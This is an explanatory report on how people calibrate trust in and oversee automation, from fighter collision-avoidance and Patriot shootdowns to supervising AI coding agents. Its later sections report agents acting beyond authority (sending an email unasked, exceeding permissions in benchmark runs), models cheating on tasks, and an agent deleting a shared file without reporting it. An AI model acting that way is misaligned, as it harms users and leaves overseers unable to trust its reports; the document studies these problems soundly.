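Suppose taking control uses two minutes of a person's time. If an error by the rover wastes ten minutes, leaving it in control saves time as long as it is right more than 80% of the time. If an error by the drone is as bad as losing 2,000 minutes, the drone has to be right more than 99.9% of the time. A better apology wouldn't make the drone that reliable, but using a human pilot might remove the need to decide whether to trust it.

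This threshold applies to the drone's reliability, whereas Webb and Hunt's proposed loop mainly tracks trust. Each robot would use signs such as fewer delegated tasks, closer monitoring, more overrides and greater physical distance to estimate how much its teammates trust it. If a crew trusted an unreliable drone completely, none of these signs would appear. Webb and Hunt include dampening for when a robot's abilities no longer suit the task, but the loop can detect this only if it has a separate estimate of reliability.

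Little of the framework has been tested. The movement synchrony study tested one possible signal of trust, and the swift-trust study examined how trust forms in new teams. Both drew on the same gas-pipe search, in which nothing adjusted trust or autonomy in response to a measurement. Webb and Hunt describe their framework as an outline, and nobody has yet shown that the whole loop improves a mission.

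Handing over control also gives work to someone who may be busy or may not have been following what the robot was doing. Army aviators understood their situation better when they chose the handoffs themselves. Webb and Hunt propose that teams agree before a mission on when autonomy should change and who takes responsibility, so that a handoff is less surprising. For the harbour operator, the agreement might be that she plans all routes by hand once visibility falls below a set distance. That rule doesn't require anyone to estimate her trust, and she could start preparing as soon as she heard about the fog on the radio.

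## What military crews' experience with autonomous systems shows

Most people in the experiments so far were students or online volunteers with little at stake beyond points or pay. Military crews train for years and can die, or kill colleagues, if they misjudge a machine. They might therefore calibrate their trust better, but their training might also teach them to trust the machine too much. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) found that few US military research programmes on autonomy and AI studied trust directly, so much of the evidence comes from interviews and accident investigations.

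### Taking the controls from a fighter pilot

Fighter pilots can fly a working aircraft into the ground when they lose their sense of which way is up or pass out from a hard manoeuvre. Older safety systems mainly gave warnings, which an unconscious pilot can't act on. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, takes control when it detects an imminent crash. It levels the wings, pulls up hard and returns control once the danger has passed. Pilots can switch the system off.

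Many pilots didn't want the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides that the US Air Force cleared for release in 2017, describes "fierce resistance" to the system, which had been in development since at least 1983. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor*, the Air Force began installing it across its F-16 fleet in 2013.

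Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, explain how the designers dealt with pilots' objections. The designers' first priority was that the system do no harm, their second was that it not get in the pilot's way, and their third was that it avoid the ground. That order makes sense because the system can't prevent crashes if pilots find it annoying enough to switch off.

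Needless activations are a serious problem because real emergencies are rare. Suppose pilots dive towards the ground 100,000 times for every dive that would end in a crash. A system that wrongly took over in one dive per 1,000 would interrupt pilots about 100 times for each aircraft it saved.

Earlier designers had used height above the ground to judge whether a warning would be a nuisance, but the Auto-GCAS team used time, because height alone doesn't show how close a jet is to crashing. At 300 metres, a jet in level flight over flat land is safe, but one diving at 200 metres per second is a second and a half from impact. Pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort, and rated their anxiety. The ratings helped the team spot when pilots had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The team could then work out the "nuisance budget", the time between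 the moment when pilots would stop resenting an automatic recovery and the last moment when one would still clear the ground.

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots who knew the system well. The pilots said they trusted it mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also mentioned its reliability in tests and a pull-up that matched their training. Two chevrons on their display move together as the system gets closer to acting, which helped them anticipate it. These answers fit the laboratory findings that performance matters most and that false alarms do particular harm. But the interviews didn't measure how much each activation raised or lowered the pilots' trust, and test pilots had seen far more of the system than most pilots would.

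Squadron pilots have less direct evidence. In a survey of 142 operational fighter pilots, only about 12% had experienced an activation. The others had to judge the system by their training, what they heard from colleagues, and the flights on which it had not intervened. Those flights answer the objection pilots cared about most, that the system would interfere with their flying.

Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* mentions the first F-16 save credited to Auto GCAS, in Syria. Thuloweit, in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, describes a trainee who lost consciousness in flight and later met the engineers and pilots who had tested the system. The 2017 slides list four confirmed saves and include the system's visibility among the things that built trust. A case like the trainee's is unusually convincing because an unconscious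 pilot could not have pulled up. The harbour operator rarely gets such clear proof that her agent was right. But four saves can't show how often the system fails to act when it should.

Lyons and colleagues also worry about overtrust. Pilots who believe the system will always save them might fly more aggressively, and the chevrons would help them judge how close to the ground they could get. The interviews didn't test whether anyone did this.

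### Two friendly aircraft over Iraq

Crews of the US Army's Patriot air defence system relied on automation with far worse results. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Patriot's radar tracks objects in the sky and its computer classifies them. The system fires only if an operator approves in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

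On 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The aircraft seemed to be coming straight at the battery. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to shoot, and they fired. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew had followed its procedures and rules of engagement.

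The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists many contributing factors. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The battery had not loaded one set of codes for recognising friendly aircraft. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the battery's crew lacked a wider picture of nearby air traffic. The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered models from around the world and was too broad for the threat from Iraq. Battery crews had also learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited before firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

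Commanders then told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, apparently so that somebody would take a second look before Patriot fired. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, explains in *Patriot Wars* how that safeguard failed. By his account, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired, and its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18.

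An Army board wanted to reprimand the officer for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair because the evidence looked much clearer in hindsight. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that the dead pilot's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the operators personally responsible.

Overtrust explains the first shootdown better than the second. By the time of the second, commanders had already begun to rely on Patriot less, but an officer still set it off by mistake. He did not intend to act on the computer's classification, and he either didn't know or didn't remember that his order would make the system fire in automatic mode.

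### Why the crews trusted Patriot

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Eight of those engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did. Patriot also rarely engaged coalition aircraft by mistake, doing so twice in about 41,000 sorties.

But there were more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile, so even that tiny error rate meant two of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. When threats are so rare, a crew needs strong evidence before it believes a new track is hostile. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's largely automatic procedures, and the training to trust its software, suited heavy missile attacks, whereas the sky over Iraq was full of friendly aircraft.

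Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, argues that the Army had taught its crews to trust the system too much. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but operators' training never covered this. After Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, its culture emphasised "trusting the system without question". Training relied on rote drills, and units put inexperienced people in key positions. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had eroded some of the skills operators needed to track aircraft.

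In laboratory studies of complacency, operators check less because their checks seldom find anything. Patriot crews' own organisation also discouraged them from checking. Stricter selection of operators would not have fixed that, and neither would a trust questionnaire, since complete trust was the answer the crews' training called for.

Hawley isn't a neutral witness, because the shootdowns vindicated his warning in a 1992 paper against using automatic mode this way. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also found that crews learned to trust the system. *Machine Failing* (2024), which uses the Patriot shootdowns as one of its four cases, puts more emphasis on how the military buys systems and develops software. The two explanations overlap, since Hawley's account also begins with designers, who automated tasks without working out what they were leaving for operators to do.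 The difference in emphasis affects the remedy, because better training would not have narrowed the computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile.

By 2017, according to Hawley, the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong, added oversight of decisions to fire, and begun teaching trainees how to question a classification. But training was not much longer, and operators still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

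After the second shootdown, the Air Force immediately overcorrected by stopping Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to get that approval, so in Hawley's view the decision took Patriot out of combat. No more missiles came, but if they had, relying on Patriot too little could also have led to deaths.

### Measuring trust in a dogfight

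DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, runs the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, which tried to measure trust before anyone depended on its AI in combat. Defense One's *US Military Testing Whether Human Pilots Can Trust Robot Wingmen* (2019) describes the programme's aim as testing how far pilots and AI trust each other in close air combat.

The method divides the pilot's attention. Javorsek (2022), in *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith*, shows a pilot wearing a helmet-mounted eye tracker and doing a mission commander's work while software handles part of a dogfight. A pilot who trusts the software should be able to concentrate on that work instead of repeatedly looking back to see what the aircraft is doing. Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* reports that the company SoarTech led the first phase of the trust research and modelled pilots' trust from their interactions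 with the system and their bodily signals.

SoarTech's early results are more about the display than about trust itself. Taylor reports that pilots in its virtual-reality cockpit liked an indicator showing whether the software classed the aircraft as attacking, defending or neither. Some wanted to see it only when the aircraft was on the defensive. A warning of sudden manoeuvres wasn't fully working when they tried it.

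Researchers have also made this kind of measurement in flight, working with the Air Force Test Pilot School. Nine pilots managed a mission while monitoring software that controlled their aircraft in a dogfight. The researchers recorded how often pilots disengaged the software, how they divided their gaze and how hard they were working, and compared these measures with conventional trust ratings. They concluded that trust could be measured live, but they couldn't classify it as appropriate, too high or too low, because that would require an equally good measure of how trustworthy the software was at each moment.

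*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) reports an experiment that ACE partly funded. Pilots did other combat tasks during real manoeuvres while the researchers simulated software being in control. When a system helped the pilots decide where to direct their attention, their trust and task performance rose and their workload fell. The higher trust is an improvement only if the pilots had trusted the software too little before.

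Javorsek also points out how little flying experience combat software has. Makers of self-driving cars have tested on public roads for millions of miles with a person ready to take over, whereas the Air Force had one suitable test aircraft in 2022 and expected ACE to add two more. He proposes fitting autonomy to whole squadrons of crewed aircraft and measuring flight hours per disengagement. That would produce far more data, but the measure also depends on the pilots. Pilots who overtrust the software will disengage it less often, so the number can improve without any change in the software.

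### Drones that fly with fighters

The Air Force plans to give fighter pilots uncrewed wingmen, which it calls Collaborative Combat Aircraft. In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot directed one of them, a YFQ-44A, in flight for the first time. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the pilot gave high-level orders and the drone's software worked out how to execute them in manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Crewed fighters had flown alongside the drones that summer without controlling them.

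The demonstration shows that a pilot can command such a drone from another cockpit. In its account, the Air Force did not say whether the pilot trusted the drone or would have noticed if it made a bad decision. We couldn't have learned much about either from a planned test in which one pilot directed one drone.

In July 2026, Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, argued that pilots and other operators would come to trust the drones through simulations and exercises, saying they have to "accumulate a basis for trust over time" (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). This is an informed opinion, and the Auto-GCAS test pilots' answers support it, since the pilots valued seeing their system work. The life-support experiments suggest that practice should include the drone's failures. If every simulated drone behaves well, more hours of practice might mainly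 produce overtrust. Hawley adds that simulators are worst at preparing people for extreme situations, when they most need to intervene.

Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition official, is worried about how much pilots will have to take in. He told a conference on 1 December 2026 that the service could "risk drowning people in the data" once it had connected everything (Trevithick, 2026, *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones*). The Air Force has already ordered two drone designs into production and wants at least 500 aircraft by 2032. Proposals have ranged from three to eight drones per crewed fighter. If each drone needed a five-second decision once a minute, three would occupy the pilot for 15 seconds of every minute and eight would do so for 40.

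Cropsey gave no measurements, but his concern affects how to interpret trust in these teams. An overloaded fighter pilot might accept a drone's plan because there is no time to check it, which would look the same as trust in a log of accepted plans. Asking pilots how much they trust the drone may not show which it was, since USAARL, the Army's aeromedical laboratory, concluded from its test of 17 aviators that self-reported trust alone can't predict their use of automation.

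PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* describes an Air Force study in which fighter pilots worked with several simulated drones, one of them unreliable. The pilots could tell the unreliable drone from the others, and it added to their workload. Unlike the volunteers in the four-aircraft experiment, they didn't appear to lose trust in the reliable drones. Perhaps experienced pilots are better at judging each machine separately, or perhaps the realistic scenario gave them more to judge by. Lyons, one of the researchers, cautioned that this was a single study and needed repeating. In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025), who work for the training company CAE, still called trust in these teams a key research gap.

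Pilots may also judge a new drone's breaches of integrity differently from those of an established one. *The Complex Relationship of AI Ethics and Trust in Human–AI Teaming* draws on interviews with 14 Air Force pilots, who saw themselves as something like parents to a machine that was still developing. They would feel responsible for its unethical actions, so these might not reduce their trust at first, but probably would once they thought the machine had matured. To trust it again, they would want to understand how it had reached its decision, and they weren't sure they could. The pilots hadn't yet flown with such a teammate, so they were predicting their own reactions.

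## How people supervise and delegate to AI agents

Unlike those Air Force pilots, many software developers already hand work to AI agents every day, and the companies that run those agents can record what the developers do.

### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records from Claude Code and finds that experienced users let Claude act without asking first more often, but also interrupt it more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions that share was over 40%. Users with about ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted, which typically takes about 45 seconds.

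Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when needed. This is plausible because a new user can refuse a bad command when prompted, which doesn't count as an interruption, while a user who has turned the prompts off has to interrupt to stop it.

But many interruptions had little to do with catching mistakes. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, which a user can notice without following the work. Others came from people who already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input no matter how closely anyone watches.

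The comparison is also between different groups of people, because users who gave up on Claude Code never reached 750 sessions. In a group of 100 new users, 20 might always approve automatically and 80 might never do so. If 16 of the 20 and 24 of the 80 keep using the product, automatic approval rises from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their habits. The users who reached 750 sessions were also unusually keen. The chart covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication in February had averaged about five a day.

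Claude Code's settings probably also explain some of the rise. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the default was to ask before every file change and shell command, so new users had to discover the alternative before they could choose it. An automated check is now the default, so a repeat of the study would have a different baseline.

The biggest gap is that the records don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments. Someone who stopped 9% of turns at random would look the same as someone who stopped exactly the 9% that were going wrong. To tell them apart, researchers would have to know which turns contained errors, as they did in the permission-prompt experiment.

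### How closely developers watch

Findings from surveys and interviews vary on how closely people monitor agents. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 40.2% of survey respondents said they let the agent run with little active monitoring.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they rarely watched agents work. Most never looked at the agent's reasoning while it was running, and noticed trouble from signs such as an unusually long run. They put their effort in beforehand, when they wrote standing instructions, agreed on a plan with the agent and split the job into small pieces, and afterwards, when they read the code it had changed. The pieces were often so small that the agent finished before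 watching became worthwhile.

One of these developers found that redirecting an agent mid-task didn't work, and would instead stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Anthropic would record that as an interruption, although most of the supervision is in rewriting the prompt. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Developers who now give agents longer tasks may have more reason to watch them.

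In a survey of developers, Wu and colleagues found no sign that those who gave agents more autonomy replaced approval with another kind of supervision. These developers tended to approve actions without close review more often when the agent did ask, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did. The survey relied on self-reports and didn't measure how closely developers watched their agents, so it can't rule out that some compensated by watching more closely.

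More developers have stepped in to keep an agent on task than to prevent damage. In the same survey, 65% had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task, 51% because it changed more than they had asked for, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. About two-thirds wanted the agent to pause before changing critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Of 21 experienced users surveyed in *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones, while two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened.

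### Finding errors in the log

A developer who hasn't watched the agent has to judge its work from the result and the log. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three Microsoft Research studies of how well people do this, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser and shows its plan, a description of each action and screenshots.

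In the first study, participants gave the agent several jobs at once. One was to work out how much a family would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, but only three participants noticed, and none of them ended up with the right answer.

The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished job. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, participants recognised 39% of wrong answers as wrong. With a checklist of the answer's requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions, they recognised 65%. A short text with links to evidence fell in between. Each summary came with different jobs, which may explain some of the difference. Participants spent 525 seconds per job with the checklist, compared with 391 with the flowchart.

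In the third study, the researchers linked the checklist and assumptions to the full log and compared this display with the ordinary log. Each participant judged four answers with each display, and half the answers were wrong. These counts follow from the published averages.

| | Ordinary log | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
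| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they missed one (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught no more errors with the redesigned display. It scored slightly better only because they accepted two more right answers, much as the 131 students choosing vehicles did with a fuller display. People caught errors 41 seconds faster on average, but with 13 cases per display, that difference could easily be due to chance. The rise in confidence is based on even fewer cases and only just reaches the usual standard for significance. If the rise is real, it matters because someone who is unsure may check a wrong answer again before using it.

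### Why a reasonable process misled people

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's method was sensible. In the aquarium job, a sensible method is to look up both kinds of ticket, multiply the daily price by four visits and subtract. Anyone can check that method at a glance, but the agent made mistakes in carrying it out. It guessed the youth price and assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price.

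A good plan is weak evidence of a good answer, because the agent can still make mistakes carrying it out. If an agent gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time and any mistake spoils the result, a perfect plan will lead to the right answer only about 60% of the time. A summary that leaves out the details makes the plan easier to approve and the mistakes harder to see. Some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done.

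Another weakness of the redesigned display was that the researchers prepared its checklist by hand from the agent's own account of its work. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick. That may be why people who missed errors felt more confident.

### Editing the plan

People might do better if they could change an agent's plan before it started. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people who used an assistant to do six everyday jobs in a simulation. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a much weaker model than today's. It wrote a plan for each job, and three of the six plans contained flaws. Some participants could edit the plans, some could approve or correct each action as the assistant worked, some could do both, and some could do neither.

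| Jobs done correctly | Neither | Correct actions | Edit plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six jobs | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Exchange currency (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Set alarms (perfect plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Plan a trip to Japan (perfect plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

The overall differences were not significant, but the results for individual tasks suggest when stepping in helps. The currency plan put two exchanges into one step, so the assistant made only one. A few people fixed this by splitting the step. People who edited the alarm plan, which was already perfect, tended to make it worse. For the Japan trip, the plan was fine, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People could fix that by correcting the assistant's action, but not by editing the plan.

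People who could only edit did ten percentage points better on the flawed currency plan than people who could do neither, but 20 points worse on the perfect alarm plan. At those rates, editing would help overall only if more than two-thirds of plans were flawed. Better models should write fewer flawed plans, which weakens the case for routine editing.

These participants had little to add, though, because the instructions contained everything the assistant needed. The harbour operator might know about fog that her agent hasn't allowed for, and developers know things about their projects that they haven't written down. Planning together makes more sense when people can give the agent that kind of information.

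Stepping in made the work more demanding and didn't help people decide which plans to trust. People who could not step in at all trusted 87% of the perfect plans and 86% of the flawed ones, so they could hardly tell them apart. But the scoring was a little unfair to them. Without help, the assistant correctly completed one of the flawed plans, for paying a credit card bill, 78% of the time, so it was reasonable to expect that plan to work. The perfect plan for a trip to Japan produced the right trip only 6% of the time, yet people who trusted it counted as well calibrated.

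### What people hand over

In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used OpenClaw, an agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. They rated it after each of five tasks. Average trust was between 3.80 and 3.95 out of 5 for finding a payment deadline, comparing internships, planning a schedule and checking an assignment before submission. It was 3.10 for writing and sending an email to a professor. The students also rated how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting, which averaged 4.65 for the email and at most 2.85 for the other tasks.

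All 20 students objected that OpenClaw had sent the email without asking for confirmation, though most thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", meaning that the user is unhappy with what the agent chose to do, not with how well it did it. The incident resembles the harbour agent's forbidden shortcut through hospital airspace. Eight students were also surprised by a smaller breach, in which the agent saved a schedule as a file without telling them.

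The email case is less clear-cut than the airspace one because sending the email was part of the job. One student admitted telling OpenClaw to send it, but still wanted "a guardrail to prevent it from taking final actions". People may expect to review an action before the agent takes it, even when their instructions literally cover it.

Pochampally and colleagues suggest that trust fell because the email reached someone else and couldn't be unsent. High stakes alone don't seem to explain the drop, since students were relaxed about the assignment check, where a mistake could have lost them marks. In that task, however, the agent only gave advice, which the student could check before submitting anything. The students also rated the email as less successful than the other results, so its quality may explain some of the lower trust. An experiment that varied these features one at a time could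 separate their effects.

When people were free to do a job themselves or give it to an assistant, risk made less difference. In *Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026), 73 students carried out 16 jobs on a website for managing posts and user accounts. One group had no assistant, one could use it or not, and one was told to use it as much as possible. Students sent the assistant an average of 0.39 messages per job for deleting records, the same as for reading them, and 0.25 for updating them, but the differences were not significant. About half of the variation in messages was between people, and some hardly used the assistant even when told to.

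Students with the assistant clicked less but didn't finish sooner. Those told to rely on it averaged 5.7 clicks per job, compared with 10 for those without it.

Dizon and colleagues measured delegation by counting messages, which is crude because a student might delete a record with one carefully worded request and need three attempts to find another. Deleting a record in an experiment also harms nobody. Still, the result is a reason to build confirmation steps into the agent rather than rely on users to hold back when an action is destructive.

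The two experiments are compatible, because one asked students how much control they wanted and the other recorded what they did. People can also differ widely in how much they delegate even if nearly all of them want a say before an agent sends an email. Wu and colleagues also found that differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, while differences between kinds of work accounted for only 2.1%. One default setting would therefore suit few people, though having agents pause before sending messages that can't be recalled might suit most.

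### Agents that ask first

An agent can also stop on its own. In Anthropic's records, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic also had Claude classify these stops. In 35%, Claude Code was offering a choice between approaches, and in 11% it was asking for approval before acting. The records can't show how many of the questions were necessary, or how often Claude Code should have asked but didn't.

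*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) measures both mistakes. Each of its 156 short scenarios gives a model an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Three computer science students chose their own answers, and the model's first score is how often it matches the majority answer.

The second score comes from 48 pairs of scenarios that are meant to differ in one respect: whether the user requested the action, how much is at stake, whether the action can be undone, or whether other people will see the result. In one pair, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files, and the agent could either move a thumbnail to the Trash, where it can be restored for 30 days, or delete it permanently. If a model is equally ready to do either, its readiness doesn't depend on whether the action can be undone. The score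 is the share of pairs in which the model's readiness to act changes in the expected direction.

The ten models agreed with the students on 51% to 73% of scenarios. Pochampally also compared each student with the other two and found 74% to 80% agreement, so the best model agreed with the students nearly as often as they agreed with each other. The models differed most in how often they acted when the students would have held back, which ranged from 20% to 59%.

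However, agreement alone can be misleading. Pochampally wrote a simple rule that mostly looked for risky-sounding words, and it agreed with the students more often than eight of the ten models did. But the rule's decision changed in only nine of the 48 pairs (19%), while the models' decisions changed in 46% to 71% of them. Pochampally wrote the rule after looking at the scenarios, so it would be a poor way to run an agent, but it shows that a system can get a respectable score without understanding permission.

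The models' answers also depended on how Pochampally put the question. Switching between equivalent wordings and layouts changed how often one model chose to act by 52.5 percentage points. Every model asked less often when it had to do the job with simulated tools than when it only judged a proposed action. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of cases when judging but in only 4.2% when using the tools.

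When an operator asks an agent what it would do, its answer may therefore be more cautious than its behaviour. We don't know why, because the two tests differed in several ways. For instance, when the models used tools, they had to come up with the action themselves, and nothing in the task mentioned permission.

Clear rules helped a great deal. When a written policy settled whether to act or ask, the three models tested chose correctly at least 97% of the time. So "Show me every email before you send it" is probably a better instruction than "use good judgement". But the policy tests were mostly short and artificial, and operators can't write rules for situations they haven't thought of.

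The main results are also limited because the scenarios are invented, three students can't represent users in general, and many of the pairs about stakes and reversibility differ in more than one way. Pochampally describes another benchmark, AuthorizationBench, which uses executable tasks based on real cases of agents exceeding their authority. Agents exceeded it in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, and less often when they had asked the user first.

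### Cues for each type of task

People might delegate better if they knew which jobs an agent was good at. Gu (2026), in *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents*, proposes working this out from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one or call a tie. Software sorts the prompts into 30 types of task and calculates two numbers for each type:

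win rate = comparisons the model won ÷ comparisons it took part in

tie rate = ties ÷ all comparisons

When a user makes a request, the system shows how it has classified the task, and the user can correct the classification. It then picks the model with the highest win rate for that type of task and explains the choice to the user. If the tie rate is above a set limit, the system treats the task as uncertain and adds a safeguard, such as a clarifying question or a check by a second model.

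Cues about the type of task could make trust more specific, so that an agent's good record in coding doesn't lead people to trust its legal advice. In Gu's tests, knowing the type of task improved predictions of which model people would prefer, but nobody has tested whether the cues help people delegate.

Users may misread the two numbers. A model that wins 70% of its comparisons is better liked than its rivals, but all the models could be wrong. A tie might mean that both answers were excellent. The votes also cover only answers to single prompts, not actions. In the students' experiment, writing the email and sending it would count as the same type of task, although the students objected only to the sending.

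## How much authority a good record can justify

An operator deciding whether to stop checking an agent needs to know how often it fails, whereas Gu's win rates measure which model people prefer. The obvious evidence is the agent's record. Suppose an improved harbour agent has planned 300 missions without a mistake. The operator can work out from that record how much risk remains, and compare it with the effort of checking.

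### What a clean record proves

If the agent fails on a share p of its tasks, and one failure makes another no more or less likely, its chance of completing n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)^n. At a failure rate of 5%, it would have almost no chance of a clean run of 300. At 0.1%, it would manage one about three times in four. Statisticians usually rule out any rate that would produce the clean run less than 5% of the time, so the highest rate still in play is the solution to

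(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This gives an upper bound that statisticians call the rule of three:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 300 missions without a failure, an agent's failure rate could still be 1%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean missions, or just over four years at 20 a day.

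The bound is the highest failure rate that fits the record, and the true rate may be far lower. A single failure raises the bound less than people might expect. The 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, so 300 missions with one failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.6%.

### When a check is worth its cost

The earlier rule for when a check is worth making also applies to delegation. With h as the chance that the check catches a failure, L as the loss if nobody catches it and k as the cost of the check, it becomes

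h × p × L > k

If a failure costs $10,000 and the agent fails on 1% of tasks, the highest rate consistent with 300 clean tasks, the average loss is $100 per task. A check that catches 13.6% of failures, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, saves $13.60 per task. One that catches 89%, as the automated check did, saves $89. If checking cost $20 per task, only the 89% check would be worth it. That cost should also include the value of good work the check stops by mistake.

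Putting the upper bound into the rule shows how long a clean record has to be before the operator can drop the check:

n > 3 × h × L ÷ k

If a check costs $1 and catches 89% of failures, an operator should keep it for about 26,700 clean tasks when a failure costs $10,000, but for only 267 when a failure costs $100. Reducing the loss will often be easier than lengthening the record. A spending limit, or a backup that lets her undo the agent's work, could take an afternoon to set up and let her drop the check more than 26,000 tasks sooner.

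This policy is cautious because it assumes the worst failure rate that fits the record. An operator who began with no idea of the rate might estimate it at nearer to 1 ÷ n, and would then stop checking after a third as many tasks. That is sensible for small losses, which average out over time, but riskier if one failure could ruin her company.

### When the work or the agent changes

These formulas treat past tasks as a fair sample of future ones. If only ten of the 300 clean missions took place in fog, the exact equation, applied to those ten, allows a failure rate in fog of up to 26%. Similarly, an agent that has tidied the same folder 300 times has shown little about how it would treat any other folder.

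A good record also tends to change the work, because people give a reliable agent harder jobs with more at stake. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a related concern from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI warns that even if the rate of cheating stays constant, more capable models could do more harm and be harder to catch. In terms of the rule, L rises and h falls while p stays the same. Suppose the agent is as reliable as before, with p at 1%, but the loss grows from $10,000 to $100,000 and the share of failures caught falls from 89% to 45%. The average damage that gets past the check then rises from $11 to $550 per task.

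The agent can also change when its developer replaces the model, and models differ widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, reports how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. The rates ran from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

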